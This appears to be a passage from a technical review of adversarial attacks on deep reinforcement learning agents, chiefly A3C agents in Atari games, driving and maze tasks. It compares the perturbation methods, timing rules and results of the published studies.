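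The A3C agents that researchers attacked also differed enough that calling A3C the "standard" target would be misleading. Even in Pong, the size of the input frames varied. Lin and colleagues used 84 × 84 pixels, as in the 2016 paper, Kos and Song used 42 × 42, and *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used 80 × 80. These frames contain 7,056, 1,764 and 6,400 numbers respectively. Since small changes add up over the inputs, the same $\varepsilon$ can amount to a stronger attack on a larger frame.

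The path-finding robot of Chen and colleagues differs even more, because it receives only local information, such as which directions are open and whether it has reached its goal, rather than an image of the whole map. Their attack adds visible obstacles to the map instead of changing pixels slightly. Researchers often attacked A3C agents in this period, but those agents had different inputs, tasks and weaknesses.

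Later surveys don't always allow a similar count. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), for example, classifies attacks by what the attacker changes, what the attacker aims for, and what the attacker knows about the model. Its summary table has no column for the victim's training algorithm.

### The shift to PPO and other algorithms

By 2020, researchers were testing attacks on newer algorithms as well as A3C. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* attacked A3C agents in Pong and Breakout, PPO agents in MuJoCo, and a DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) agent in the driving simulator TORCS. DDPG is designed for continuous actions. One of the paper's attacks requires training a second agent to choose when and how to interfere. The researchers trained this agent with PPO, even in the Atari games,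 where the victim was an A3C agent.

Researchers attacked a wider range of victim agents partly because they were interested in continuous control. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, reports the criticism that earlier attacks were not general enough, and gives the work of Lin and colleagues as an example. Their rule for timing an attack compares the agent's most and least preferred actions. This works when the agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves, but a steering angle can take any value within a range, so there is no list to compare.

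A3C can handle continuous actions too, so the change of tasks doesn't fully explain why researchers moved on. Its reputation also faded. In 2017, Lin and colleagues called A3C and DQN "state-of-the-art". *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to DSAC-T, CQL and IQL. DSAC-T is a version of SAC (soft actor-critic), which rewards an agent for varied actions as well as high scores. CQL and IQL can learn from recorded data alone. If researchers choose which algorithms to attack from among the best available, they will switch as better ones appear.

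The same change is visible in path finding. Chen and colleagues considered A3C the best choice in 2018, but *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses PPO for both its undefended baseline and the agents it trains to resist attack.

Age alone doesn't make researchers drop an algorithm, however. DQN is older than A3C, but *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) still attacked only a DQN agent, in a simulation of motorway driving. The paper mentions A3C only when reviewing earlier attacks. The DQN agent came from Stable-Baselines3, a library that offers A2C instead of A3C. Well-maintained code may have helped keep DQN in use, although Mohan and colleagues don't say so.

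### Is A3C still worth attacking?

A3C still appears in new robustness research, but in a minor role. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) introduces a training method meant to make agents more robust. The main experiments use PPO and compare six training methods under three kinds of attack. An appendix repeats the comparison with A3C for three of the methods and one attack, under the label "Another RL algorithm". The paper gives no further reason for choosing A3C.

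A check of this kind is useful because a defence might depend on some detail of PPO, but it does little to connect new results with the A3C studies of 2017, because the tasks and attacks were different. Andam and colleagues trained their A3C agents to control simulated bodies in MuJoCo, whereas Kos and Song, and Lin and colleagues, attacked agents that played Atari games from images.

Researchers now make their results comparable mainly by using the same tasks and perturbation sizes. For this reason, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the usual limit for each environment. Andam and colleagues do the same, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.15 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d. These limits apply to physical measurements, so they can't be compared directly with limits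 on pixels.

Testing another algorithm thoroughly also takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent in their main experiments, because the attack settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another. Testing the six methods took about 8,292 processor-hours per environment. Repeating these tests for A3C would roughly double the computation, which may explain why their A3C test is so much smaller.

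Reusing old code makes it easier to compare results, but the results may then share the same mistakes. Andam and colleagues found that a widely reused program for training robust agents mistakenly added too little noise when searching for harmful perturbations. Later programs built on this code had the same error. Many of them also depend on versions of MuJoCo that nobody maintains any more.

PPO is usually the better starting point for testing a new defence, because there are more recent results to compare against. A3C remains the right choice for testing a claim from the 2017 papers, for example by running a stronger attack on the same kind of Pong agent. Such a test should use the original input size, network and way of choosing actions, and ideally the original weights.

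## Can small changes to the image defeat an A3C agent?

Small changes to the image can defeat an A3C agent, at least if the attacker has the agent's weights and can write directly into the network's input. Huang and colleagues showed this in four Atari games in 2017. Kos and Song found that random noise has to be much stronger to do similar damage in Pong. Attackers who lack the weights usually do worse.

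### The agents under attack

Huang and colleagues chose Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders to cover a variety of situations. They trained agents for each game with A3C, TRPO and DQN. All the agents used the small network architecture from the 2013 DQN paper, so architecture cannot explain differences between the algorithms. Each A3C agent trained for 200 million steps with 18 workers, which took a day and a half to two days.

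For each of the 12 combinations of game and algorithm, the researchers trained five policies from different random weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. For Seaquest, only one A3C policy qualified. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes. This selection ensured that the attacks targeted competent agents, but three policies are too few to show how much vulnerability varies between training runs.

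### Applying FGSM without a correct answer

With the agent's preferred action $a^*$ standing in for the correct answer, the loss for an input $x$ is

$$J(x) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x).$$

In terms of A3C's action scores $z_b$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_b \pi(b \mid x)\, \nabla_x z_b - \nabla_x z_{a^*}.$$

Suppose the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.6, "down" 0.3 and "stay" 0.1. The gradient is $-0.4$ times the gradient of the score for "up", plus 0.3 times that for "down" and 0.1 times that for "stay". The attack brightens a pixel if doing so would, on balance, lower the score for "up" relative to the others, and darkens it in the opposite case.

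An agent that is almost certain of its action is also vulnerable to FGSM. If "up" has a probability of 0.999, the gradient is very small, but FGSM uses only its sign and still changes each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$.

Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the attack uses the same gradient but changes each input in proportion to it, so the changes are concentrated on the pixels that matter most. Under the $\ell_1$ limit, the attack pushes inputs to black or white one at a time, in order of gradient magnitude, largest first, until it reaches the limit.

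If the preferred action is poor, the attack may do no harm or even help. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that such attacks sometimes raised the scores of DQN and PPO agents. A changed action may also make no difference to the game. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found only three distinct effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing.

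### How far returns fell

In many cases, an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut the agent's return by half or more. At the same $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_1$ attack did the most damage. Agents trained with each of the three algorithms were vulnerable, but DQN agents were more so, especially to $\ell_\infty$ attacks on three of the four games.

Huang and colleagues plotted the A3C results as curves without giving a separate percentage, so the 50% figure describes many of the combinations they tested rather than A3C in particular. An agent can also lose half its return without being defeated. For example, a Pong agent whose score drops from 21 to 10.5 still wins comfortably.

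*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for attacks on A3C agents with the same kind of network. FGSM left them with 12% of their nominal return in Chopper Command and 9% in Breakout. In Pong, their average score fell from 21 to −20.35, close to the worst possible score of −21. However, these attacks were stronger than the 2017 ones, with the $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation capped at 1.5, about nine times the cap that corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

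### Would random noise do the same?

An agent trained only on clean game frames might fail whenever somebody alters them, even if the changes weren't computed from the gradient. Kos and Song tested this on their A3C agent in Pong by comparing random noise, which added between 0 and $\beta$ to each pixel, with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$. In both cases they altered every frame, which later turned out to be unnecessary.

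Noise with $\beta = 0.02$ had little effect, while noise with $\beta = 0.05$ severely reduced the agent's score. FGSM succeeded at much lower levels. Kos and Song describe the difference as "an order of magnitude" in one place and "orders of magnitude" in another. We can't tell which is right from the levels they tested, because 0.05 is ten times 0.005 but 50 times 0.001.

Their noise was also unusual because it could only brighten the picture. With $\beta = 0.05$, it brightened pixels by 0.025 on average, and this overall shift does not cancel out across pixels as noise with random signs tends to. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the overall brightening.

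*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a cleaner comparison for A2C, using the same $\varepsilon$ for both. The ranges in the last column cover four versions of the FGSM attack.

| Game (A2C agent) | ε | No attack | Random noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.008 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 14,394 | 47 to 193 |
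| Space Invaders | 0.014 | 634 | 459 | 80 to 183 |
| BeamRider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 208 to 529 |

FGSM made the agent lose every point in Pong, while noise did not lower its score. Noise noticeably lowered the average score only in Space Invaders. For these agents, the direction of the change to the image mattered much more than its size.

Kos and Song also mapped how their agent's action changed as they altered a single frame. One axis of the map followed the FGSM perturbation and the other followed a random direction perpendicular to it. Because A3C samples its actions from a probability distribution, they drew seven samples at each point and plotted the most common action. Even after they merged actions with the same effect, the map was divided into many small regions, so a small change to the frame could change the agent's action.

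### Attacks without the victim's weights

Huang and colleagues tested transfer between policies trained with the same algorithm and settings, and between algorithms, for example from a DQN agent to an A3C agent. They tried every available pairing, so a game with three A3C policies had six pairings within A3C. Seaquest had only one A3C policy, so there were none for that game.

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) point out that both kinds of attacker still have access to the training environment and know the structure of the victim's network. These are gray-box attacks by NIST's definitions.

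The attacks became weaker as the attacker knew less. Perturbations computed on the victim lowered returns the most, followed by those computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm, and then by those computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm. In most games, even this last kind lowered returns significantly, especially at larger $\varepsilon$.

The linear approximation behind FGSM suggests why. Let $g$ be the victim's gradient and $h$ the substitute's. The attacker adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(h)$, which changes the victim's loss by about

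$$\varepsilon \sum_i g_i\, \mathrm{sign}(h_i).$$

Changing a pixel helps the attacker if the two gradients have the same sign there, and hurts otherwise. If all entries of $g$ are about equally large and a share $p$ of the signs agree, the attack has $2p - 1$ times its full effect. The attack therefore keeps 20% of its effect when 60% of the signs agree, and none when 50% agree. On a Pong input, 20% would still be about 34 times the typical effect of noise with random signs, so a substitute can be useful without being a close copy.

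Experiments on DQN and PPO agents fit this explanation. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) computed perturbations on networks that had learned different but related tasks. Perturbations from a network trained to predict the victim's actions worked about as well as those from a separately trained agent. Those from a network trained to predict the next frame generally did worse, presumably because that network relied on different parts of the picture.

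The $\ell_1$ attack was an exception to the general decline. Huang and colleagues found that, for most games and algorithms, it worked nearly as well when transferred between algorithms as when computed on the victim itself. They don't explain this, but a fake ball in Pong would probably mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball, whatever its exact gradient.

The A3C results of He and colleagues show how much less effective FGSM can be when the attack is transferred from a substitute model. Their substitutes were trained with other algorithms and had different network structures, so this attacker knew less about the target agent than the 2017 attacker did.

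| Game (A3C agent) | No attack | FGSM, victim's weights | FGSM, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.4 | 20.3 |
| Chopper Command | 3,864 | 468 | 2,212 |
| Breakout | 384.5 | 35.5 | 120.4 |

He and colleagues give two reasons for the decline: the substitute's gradients don't match the way the victim makes decisions, and the perturbations fit the substitute too closely. The Pong agent was still vulnerable to a transferred attack when FGSM failed to transfer. A different method, which learns from recorded attacks and takes earlier perturbations into account, reduced the agent's score to −18.45 without access to its weights.

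Zhao and colleagues are more sceptical. Their attacker had no access to the training environment and no knowledge of the network or algorithm. It could only watch the agent play and train a network to predict the agent's actions. This network was about 90% accurate on average. In a simple pole-balancing task, the resulting perturbations changed the actions of DQN, A2C and Rainbow (an extended version of DQN) agents more often than random noise did. But they lowered scores hardly more than noise, both in that task and in Atari tests with DQN. Zhao and colleagues concluded that earlier studies should have used noise as their baseline.

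That criticism applies to Huang and colleagues, who report no comparison with noise. It doesn't overturn the results for attackers who have the victim's weights, since FGSM clearly beat noise in the A3C and A2C experiments above. Transferred attacks can also do more than add noise. Inkawhich and colleagues found that small random noise hurt their agents, so they first trained the agents to cope with it, and transferred perturbations still lowered the agents' scores. However, these attacks depend on gradients, and a network that accurately predicts an agent's actions may not have similar gradients.

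### Changes too small to save

Saving a perturbed frame as an 8-bit image rounds brightness to steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. If a pixel's original brightness falls on one of these steps, rounding erases any change smaller than half a step, such as 0.001. A change of 0.005 shrinks to one step, which is 78% of its original size.

Huang and colleagues point this out and present it as evidence of how hard the attack would be to notice. It also means the attacker has to alter the numbers inside the program. Later experiments often do the same. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), for example, adds the perturbation to frames that the program has already shrunk and turned grey. An attacker with that much control over the program could perhaps replace the agent's actions directly, which makes the 0.001 attack less worrying in practice.

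FGSM as described in 2017 perturbs all four frames in the stack. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot change frames the agent has already stored, so they perturb only the newest one. The attacker can therefore change only 7,056 of the 28,224 inputs at each step, although each altered frame stays in the stack for the next three steps.

Research on image classifiers confirms that rounding matters mainly for very small perturbations. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that rounding rarely affects FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but can weaken attacks that make smaller changes. In that study, searching through whole-number pixel values, one pixel at a time, always restored the attack. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that some attacks stop just past the border between two classes, so rounding can push the image back across it. *DMS* (2024) uses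 the gradient to decide whether to round each pixel up or down.

These repairs cannot make an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ work, because no whole step fits within the limit. Whole steps do fit within the other limits. At the same $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_1$ budget allows 7,197 of the values in a Pong input to change by one full step. Since the $\ell_1$ attack was the most damaging in the 2017 tests, the finding that small budgets can hurt A3C agents does not depend on changes that rounding would erase. However, an attack that turns black pixels white is easier to see.

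Attacks that change pixels by whole brightness steps can also defeat A3C under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked undefended A3C agents with ten iterations of PGD on every frame, allowing each pixel to change by at most one, three or five brightness steps. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Game (A3C agent) | No attack | 1 step (0.0039) | 3 steps (0.0118) | 5 steps (0.0196) |
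|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.9 |
| BankHeist | 1,109 | 1,103 | 535 | 115 |
| RoadRunner | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |

A change of five brightness steps, about 2% of the range, was enough to ruin the agent's play in all three games. A change of one step did little harm in any of them.

The Pong result is surprising because Kos and Song's A3C agent succumbed to a weaker attack at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, less than a tenth of the $\varepsilon$ that Oikarinen and colleagues' agent withstood. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons for their agents' resistance. Their network has max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small area and so discard many small changes, and A3C's random choice of actions during training may help an agent learn to recover from occasional mistakes. The agents also acted greedily in these tests, which can make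 a policy look more robust. Kos and Song's agent had a different input size and came from a different program.

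## How few changes does an attacker need, and when?

Altering every frame, as Huang and colleagues did, wastes most of the attacker's effort. In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is on the far side of the screen, because the agent has time to bring the paddle back, but the same move can lose the point just before the ball arrives. Lin and colleagues show both cases in one game. A perturbation at step 84 changed the agent's move from up to down, and the agent then missed the ball. A perturbation at step 25 had no effect on the reward.

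If the agent prefers action $a^*$ and the attacker makes it take $a'$ once, the expected loss is

$$Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a').$$

If two actions have values of 0.51 and 0.50, an agent forced to take the worse one loses 0.01 of a point, compared with 1.5 points if the values are 0.9 and −0.6. But A3C doesn't learn action values, so the attacker has to estimate the loss in some other way.

An attacker who can choose whether to attack at each step of a 1,000-step game has $2^{1000}$ possible schedules, or about $10^{301}$, which is too many to try, and each attack changes the frames that follow. Researchers therefore use simpler rules to decide when to attack. They usually want to alter few frames because frequent changes are easier to detect, and sometimes because computing each perturbation takes time.

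### Attacking when the value estimate is high

Kos and Song used the value estimate of their A3C agent in Pong to time their attack, because they wanted to disrupt the agent when it was close to scoring. They computed the estimate on the unaltered frame and added an FGSM perturbation only if the estimate exceeded 1.4. Estimates above 1 are possible because the return includes several future points.

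For comparison, they also perturbed every tenth frame. Both attacks used $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and altered about the same number of frames per episode, 120 with the value rule and 125 without it. The value-guided attack did much more harm than the evenly spaced one, which was not very effective.

However, the comparison doesn't prove that the value estimate finds the right moments. The 120 guided perturbations probably came in runs, since the estimate usually changes little from one frame to the next. The evenly spaced ones were always nine clean frames apart, which gave the agent time to correct each mistake. Some of the difference may therefore come from perturbing several frames in a row. Runs of the same length at random moments would have been a better control.

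A high value also means that the agent is doing well, which doesn't show whether its next move matters. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is certain to score and the estimate should be high, but no action can change the result. The rule worked for one agent in one game, and the threshold of 1.4 would have to change for a game with a different scoring system.

Evenly spaced attacks remain useful as a test. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, includes attacks on every $n$th frame to find out whether occasional errors build up in the agent's memory.

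### Reusing an old perturbation

To save computation, Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and adding it unchanged to the nine frames that followed. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. Successive Pong frames are nearly identical, so a perturbation that works on one will often work on the next. The attacker computes a tenth as many gradients but still alters every frame, so the attack is no harder to detect.

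In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) averaged the gradients from the first frames of an episode to make one perturbation, then applied it to every later frame. They tested this on DQN and DDPG agents, not A3C. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the attacker computes a single perturbation before the game begins. Adding it took about 0.027 milliseconds per frame, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks. With $\varepsilon$ as small as 0.01, the perturbation could wipe out an agent's entire return in Atari games.

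### Attacking when the agent is confident

Lin and colleagues used the agent's action probabilities instead. They reasoned that an agent with no strong preference will do about equally well whatever it does, while a strong preference means that the choice matters. Their "strategically-timed attack" measures the gap between the most and least likely actions:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s).$$

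Suppose the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.85, "stay" 0.10 and "down" 0.05. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.80, so an attacker with a threshold of 0.6 would attack. If the probabilities were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the gap would be 0.15 and the attacker would wait.

When the gap passed the threshold, Lin and colleagues tried to make the agent take its least likely action, "down" in this example. FGSM only pushes the agent away from its preferred action, so they used a method by Carlini and Wagner that takes many small steps to search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. They stopped the search once no pixel differed by more than 0.007, or just under two brightness steps. Xiao and colleagues class this method as too slow to use in real time.

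Lin and colleagues tested A3C and DQN agents in Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They varied the threshold to find the lowest share of steps at which the timed attack did as much damage as attacking every step. That share averaged 25% across both algorithms and all five games, so it is not a measurement of A3C alone. DQN was more vulnerable than A3C in most of the games, which led them to suggest that stronger agents may be more robust.

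They report no comparison with attacks on a random 25% of steps. The result shows that an attacker can leave most frames unchanged, but not how much the timing rule contributes to this.

The rule also depends on how a game defines its actions. In Pong, some actions have the same effect. If the agent splits each probability in the example evenly between two equivalent actions, the largest becomes 0.425 and the smallest 0.025. The gap between them falls from 0.80 to 0.40, even though the agent is just as sure which way to move. An attacker therefore has to choose a threshold for each game, and possibly for each agent.

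Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, chose when to attack using the entropy of all the action probabilities instead of the gap between two of them. They divided the entropy by its maximum, so that 0 means certainty and 1 means no preference, and attacked when the result was low. Probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 give 0.47. Their attacker queried the policy repeatedly, without needing the victim's weights, and used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate changes by selection and random variation.

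They attacked agents trained with DQN, A2C, PPO and ACKTR, a relative of A2C, on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing one pixel in about six of 535 frames cut the DQN agent's average score from 224 to 13.7. Breakout gives the player five lives, so this is roughly one altered frame per life. With the same settings, the attack altered 27 frames of the PPO agent's games and also lowered its score considerably.

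### Steering the agent to a chosen state

An attacker may want a particular outcome, such as a car hitting a certain obstacle, rather than just a low score. Lin and colleagues designed what they called an "enchanting attack" for this purpose. It tries to bring the agent to a chosen state $H$ steps later, and repeats four operations:

1. A planner proposes 2,000 sequences of $H$ actions, and a video-prediction model predicts the final frame of each.
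2. The planner keeps the 400 sequences whose final frames are closest to the target, generates new ones that resemble them, and after several rounds picks the best.
3. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of that sequence.
4. The game moves on, and the attacker makes a new plan from the new frame.

Planning again at every step lets the attacker recover if the agent doesn't take the intended action. The prediction model follows the design in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015). That design's predictions roughly 100 steps ahead were useful for controlling some games. The model needs no information about the victim, but the attacker still needs the victim's weights to compute the perturbations.

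To choose targets without bias, Lin and colleagues saved the game at ten stages, played $H$ random actions from each, and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved game and attacked. For $H$ below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games, against both A3C and DQN agents.

The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear or move at random. The prediction model cannot forecast what they will do, so its final frame may show enemies where they never appear, and the planner then chooses actions for a future that doesn't happen. Replanning corrects for errors already made, but not for random events still to come.

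The success rates may overstate how much control the attacker had. An attempt counted as a success if the final image was close enough to the target image, but the ball in Pong covers so few pixels that an image might pass with the ball in the wrong place. Over short distances, an agent that wasn't attacked might also end up close to the target, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Their targets were also ordinary game states, and a well-trained agent might be harder to steer into a disaster.

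### Looking ahead, or training a second agent

In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues criticized the confidence rule for ignoring what happens after the current step. They proposed two alternatives.

Their "critical point attack" predicts the damage before striking. The attacker trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker first predicts the state $s_{t+M}$ that the agent will reach $M$ steps later if left alone. Then the attacker goes through every possible sequence of $N$ forced actions and predicts the state $s'_{t+M}$ that each would lead to. A function $T$ measures how dangerous a state is, and the attacker strikes if

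$$|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})| > \Delta.$$

In the driving simulator TORCS, $T$ is the distance between the car and the centre of the road. Suppose the car would be 0.1 from the centre in three steps if left alone, but 1.0 after one forced turn of the wheel. The difference is 0.9, so an attacker with a threshold of 0.8 would attack. In the Atari games, $T$ combines the distance between ball and paddle with the probability that the ball will reach the agent's edge of the screen. With Pong's six actions and $N = 2$, the attacker has to check 36 action sequences.

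Their "antagonist attack" needs no such function. The attacker trains a second agent, the antagonist, whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, the antagonist chooses whether to attack and which action the victim should take, and it may attack only a fixed number of times. Both attacks use Carlini and Wagner's method to force the chosen action. The paper states no limit on the size of the perturbations, so readers cannot tell from its step counts how visible the changes were.

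Of the main victims, only the Atari agents used A3C. Sun and colleagues also trained an A3C agent for TORCS to allow a comparison with the confidence rule. That rule needs a list of actions, so the agent could choose from only seven steering angles. The table shows how many steps each attack had to alter against the A3C agents.

| Attack on an A3C agent | Pong | Breakout | TORCS, seven angles |
|---|---|---|---|
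| Critical point attack | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Antagonist attack | 3 | 3 | not reported |
| Confidence rule of Lin and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 80 |

The Atari numbers appear to refer to one point or life, not a whole game, because the six steps in Pong were 9.0% of the total, which implies only about 67 steps. At two altered steps per point, an attacker would need to alter about 42 steps to make the agent lose a full game 21 to 0. That is still well below the 120 perturbations per episode that Kos and Song used, but the table makes the gap look larger than it is.

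The confidence rule needed 9.0% of steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout here, far fewer than the 25% reported in 2017. In TORCS, it needed 20% of a 400-step episode. The critical point attack's advantage was therefore modest on the Atari games and large only in TORCS.

The antagonist attack also worked against the PPO agents in MuJoCo. One altered step was enough for Hopper, two for a pole-balancing task, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah.

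### What the attacker has to know

Fewer altered frames usually require more preparation or more knowledge.

| Timing rule | What the attacker needs to choose the moment |
|---|---|
| High value estimate | The output of the victim's value network |
| High confidence | The victim's action probabilities |
| Critical point attack | The victim's policy, a model of the environment and a measure of danger |
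| Antagonist attack | Many practice episodes against the victim, with its rewards |

An attacker without the weights could estimate a policy's action probabilities by watching many decisions, but the agent's behaviour does not reveal the value estimate. The value rule is therefore harder for such an attacker to use, although they could train a separate value network.

The critical point attack requires the most from an attacker. For the Atari games, Sun and colleagues predicted the contents of the game's memory instead of images, because memory gives the ball's position directly. They trained the prediction model on about 20 million frames. An attacker who can read the game's memory has much better information than the agent. The attack also needs a suitable measure of danger, which is easy to define for Pong or for a car on a road, but harder for a task in which many things can go wrong.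 Sun and colleagues tried using predicted reward instead, but it became inaccurate over longer predictions.

All of these rules require the attacker to see the clean frame, decide whether to attack, and insert the perturbation before the agent acts. In the tests on A3C, the attacker also needed the agent's weights to compute the perturbation.

### Is confidence a sound sign of importance?

The TORCS experiment gives a counterexample. The confidence rule tended to trigger attacks on a straight stretch of road, where the A3C agent strongly preferred one action because it earned more reward, but a mistake there was easy to correct. The critical point attack came at a corner, where the car was less stable and one wrong turn could cause a crash.

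The way A3C trains its policy suggests why this happens. Suppose that training has settled, and that in each state the policy strikes the best balance between high action values and the entropy bonus with weight $\beta$. The action probabilities are then proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, so

$$Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi(a_2 \mid s)}.$$

With the 2016 setting of $\beta = 0.01$, probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05 correspond to a difference of only $0.01 \times \ln 17$, or about 0.03 of a point in Pong. A difference of 0.1 would raise the gap between the probabilities to almost 1, and a difference of 1 would produce nearly the same gap. The gap can therefore separate moments that matter a little from those that don't matter at all, but it can't identify the most important ones. This is only a rough guide, because real networks never converge so exactly.

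Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play Pong and the shooting game Beamrider with A3C and with APE-X, a distributed relative of DQN. They saved each game at a chosen step, replaced the agent's next $n$ actions with random ones, and then let the agent continue. They repeated this many times to find the average loss of discounted reward, which they compared with the agent's confidence at the chosen step. For A3C, they measured confidence as the difference between the largest and smallest log probabilities, which, unlike the gap, doesn't flatten out near 1.

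The relationship was "noisy" and "weak". In Beamrider, one random action had very little effect on the A3C agent unless the difference in log probabilities exceeded 5, meaning the best action was at least 148 times as likely as the worst. Even at the highest confidence levels, many sets of up to four random actions had almost no effect. In Pong, the agent also seemed to make the opposite error, underestimating the importance of some situations, although it won by 20 to 21 points on average.

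Confidence was still somewhat related to danger. The A3C agent's confidence just before losing its ship in Beamrider was among the top 5% of all steps in 47% of cases, compared with 22% for APE-X. If confidence were unrelated to danger, both figures would be about 5%. However, these losses happened without any attack, and random actions are not the same as the harmful ones an attacker would choose.

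Grushin and colleagues also point out that the action a policy ranks last may not be a bad one. Training rarely teaches an agent to rank its poor options accurately, since the agent almost never takes them. This affects both the timing rule and the choice of target in the 2017 attack, because both depend on the least likely action.

Several later methods estimate the effect on reward instead of relying on confidence. *RICE* (2024) uses StateMask, which trains a network to find the steps at which random actions leave the agent's final reward unchanged, and treats the remaining steps as important. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts how far an attack would lower action values over the coming steps, and is most likely to strike where the predicted drop is largest. In *Less is More* (2024), a trained adversary with a limited number of strikes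 attacks driving agents. In most tests, it caused collisions in more than 70% of episodes by altering three or four steps, about 10% of an episode.

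## What happens when the environment or the training is altered?

An agent can fail even if its observations are accurate. Chen and colleagues added barriers to mazes that stopped or badly delayed A3C agents, although there was still a way around. Other researchers pushed against a pendulum that an A3C agent was trying to balance. Researchers have also moved the hazards in a small grid world and tampered with training so that an agent learned a hidden weakness, but these experiments used synchronous algorithms, so their results belong with those for A2C.

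### Barriers in a maze

The robot in Chen and colleagues' experiments has to cross a square grid with randomly placed obstacles. They trained an A3C agent on each map, added a barrier to the map, and ran the trained agent again. The agent's own value estimate told them where to put the barrier:

1. They read off the value estimate for every position on the map. It was lowest near the start and the obstacles, and highest near the destination.
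2. Beginning at the start, they followed the direction in which the value rose fastest and recorded the points along the way.
3. They fitted a smooth curve to these points.
4. They drew a parallel curve on each side, through the nearest existing obstacle. If one side had no obstacles, they used the edge of the map. They called the strip between the two curves the "gradient band".
5. They placed a barrier across the band, in a different row or column each time.

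An $N \times N$ map yields $2(N-1)$ altered maps, so a 10 × 10 map yields 18 and a 100 × 100 map yields 198. A3C learns to prefer actions that lead to higher values, so the band probably follows the agent's usual route and the barriers cut across it.

Chen and colleagues scored each attack with the formula

$$F = \omega_1 \max(0,\, T - T_0) + \omega_2\, d,$$

where $T$ is the time the robot took, $T_0$ is the longest time they considered normal, and $d$ is the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the destination. The weights add up to 1, and $\omega_2$ is the larger because failing to arrive is worse than arriving late. An attack counted as a success if $F$ was above zero, so a robot that arrived one second too late counted the same as one that never arrived.

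On one sample map, the robot passed one barrier in 8 seconds, for a score of 0. With a different barrier it took 109 seconds and the score was 19.75. That score and two other published scores are consistent with a limit of 30 seconds and a time weight of 0.25, since 0.25 × (109 − 30) = 19.75. A third barrier on the same map kept the robot from arriving but scored only 17.27, so the formula doesn't always rank failures as intended. This doesn't affect the success rates, which depend only on whether the score is above zero.

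Chen and colleagues tested 10,000 maps, 1,000 for each of ten sizes. The share of barriers that worked ranged from 91.91% on the largest maps to 96.59% on 20 × 20 maps. Most of the barriers that failed were close to the start or the destination. They did not compare the barriers with randomly placed ones, so it's unclear how much the value estimate helped.

As a defence, they retrained the agent with one successful barrier for each map, then tested it on all the other barriers that had defeated the old agent. This is a form of adversarial training, which researchers also use against pixel perturbations. The table compares the training time with that of conventional adversarial training, which uses many examples.

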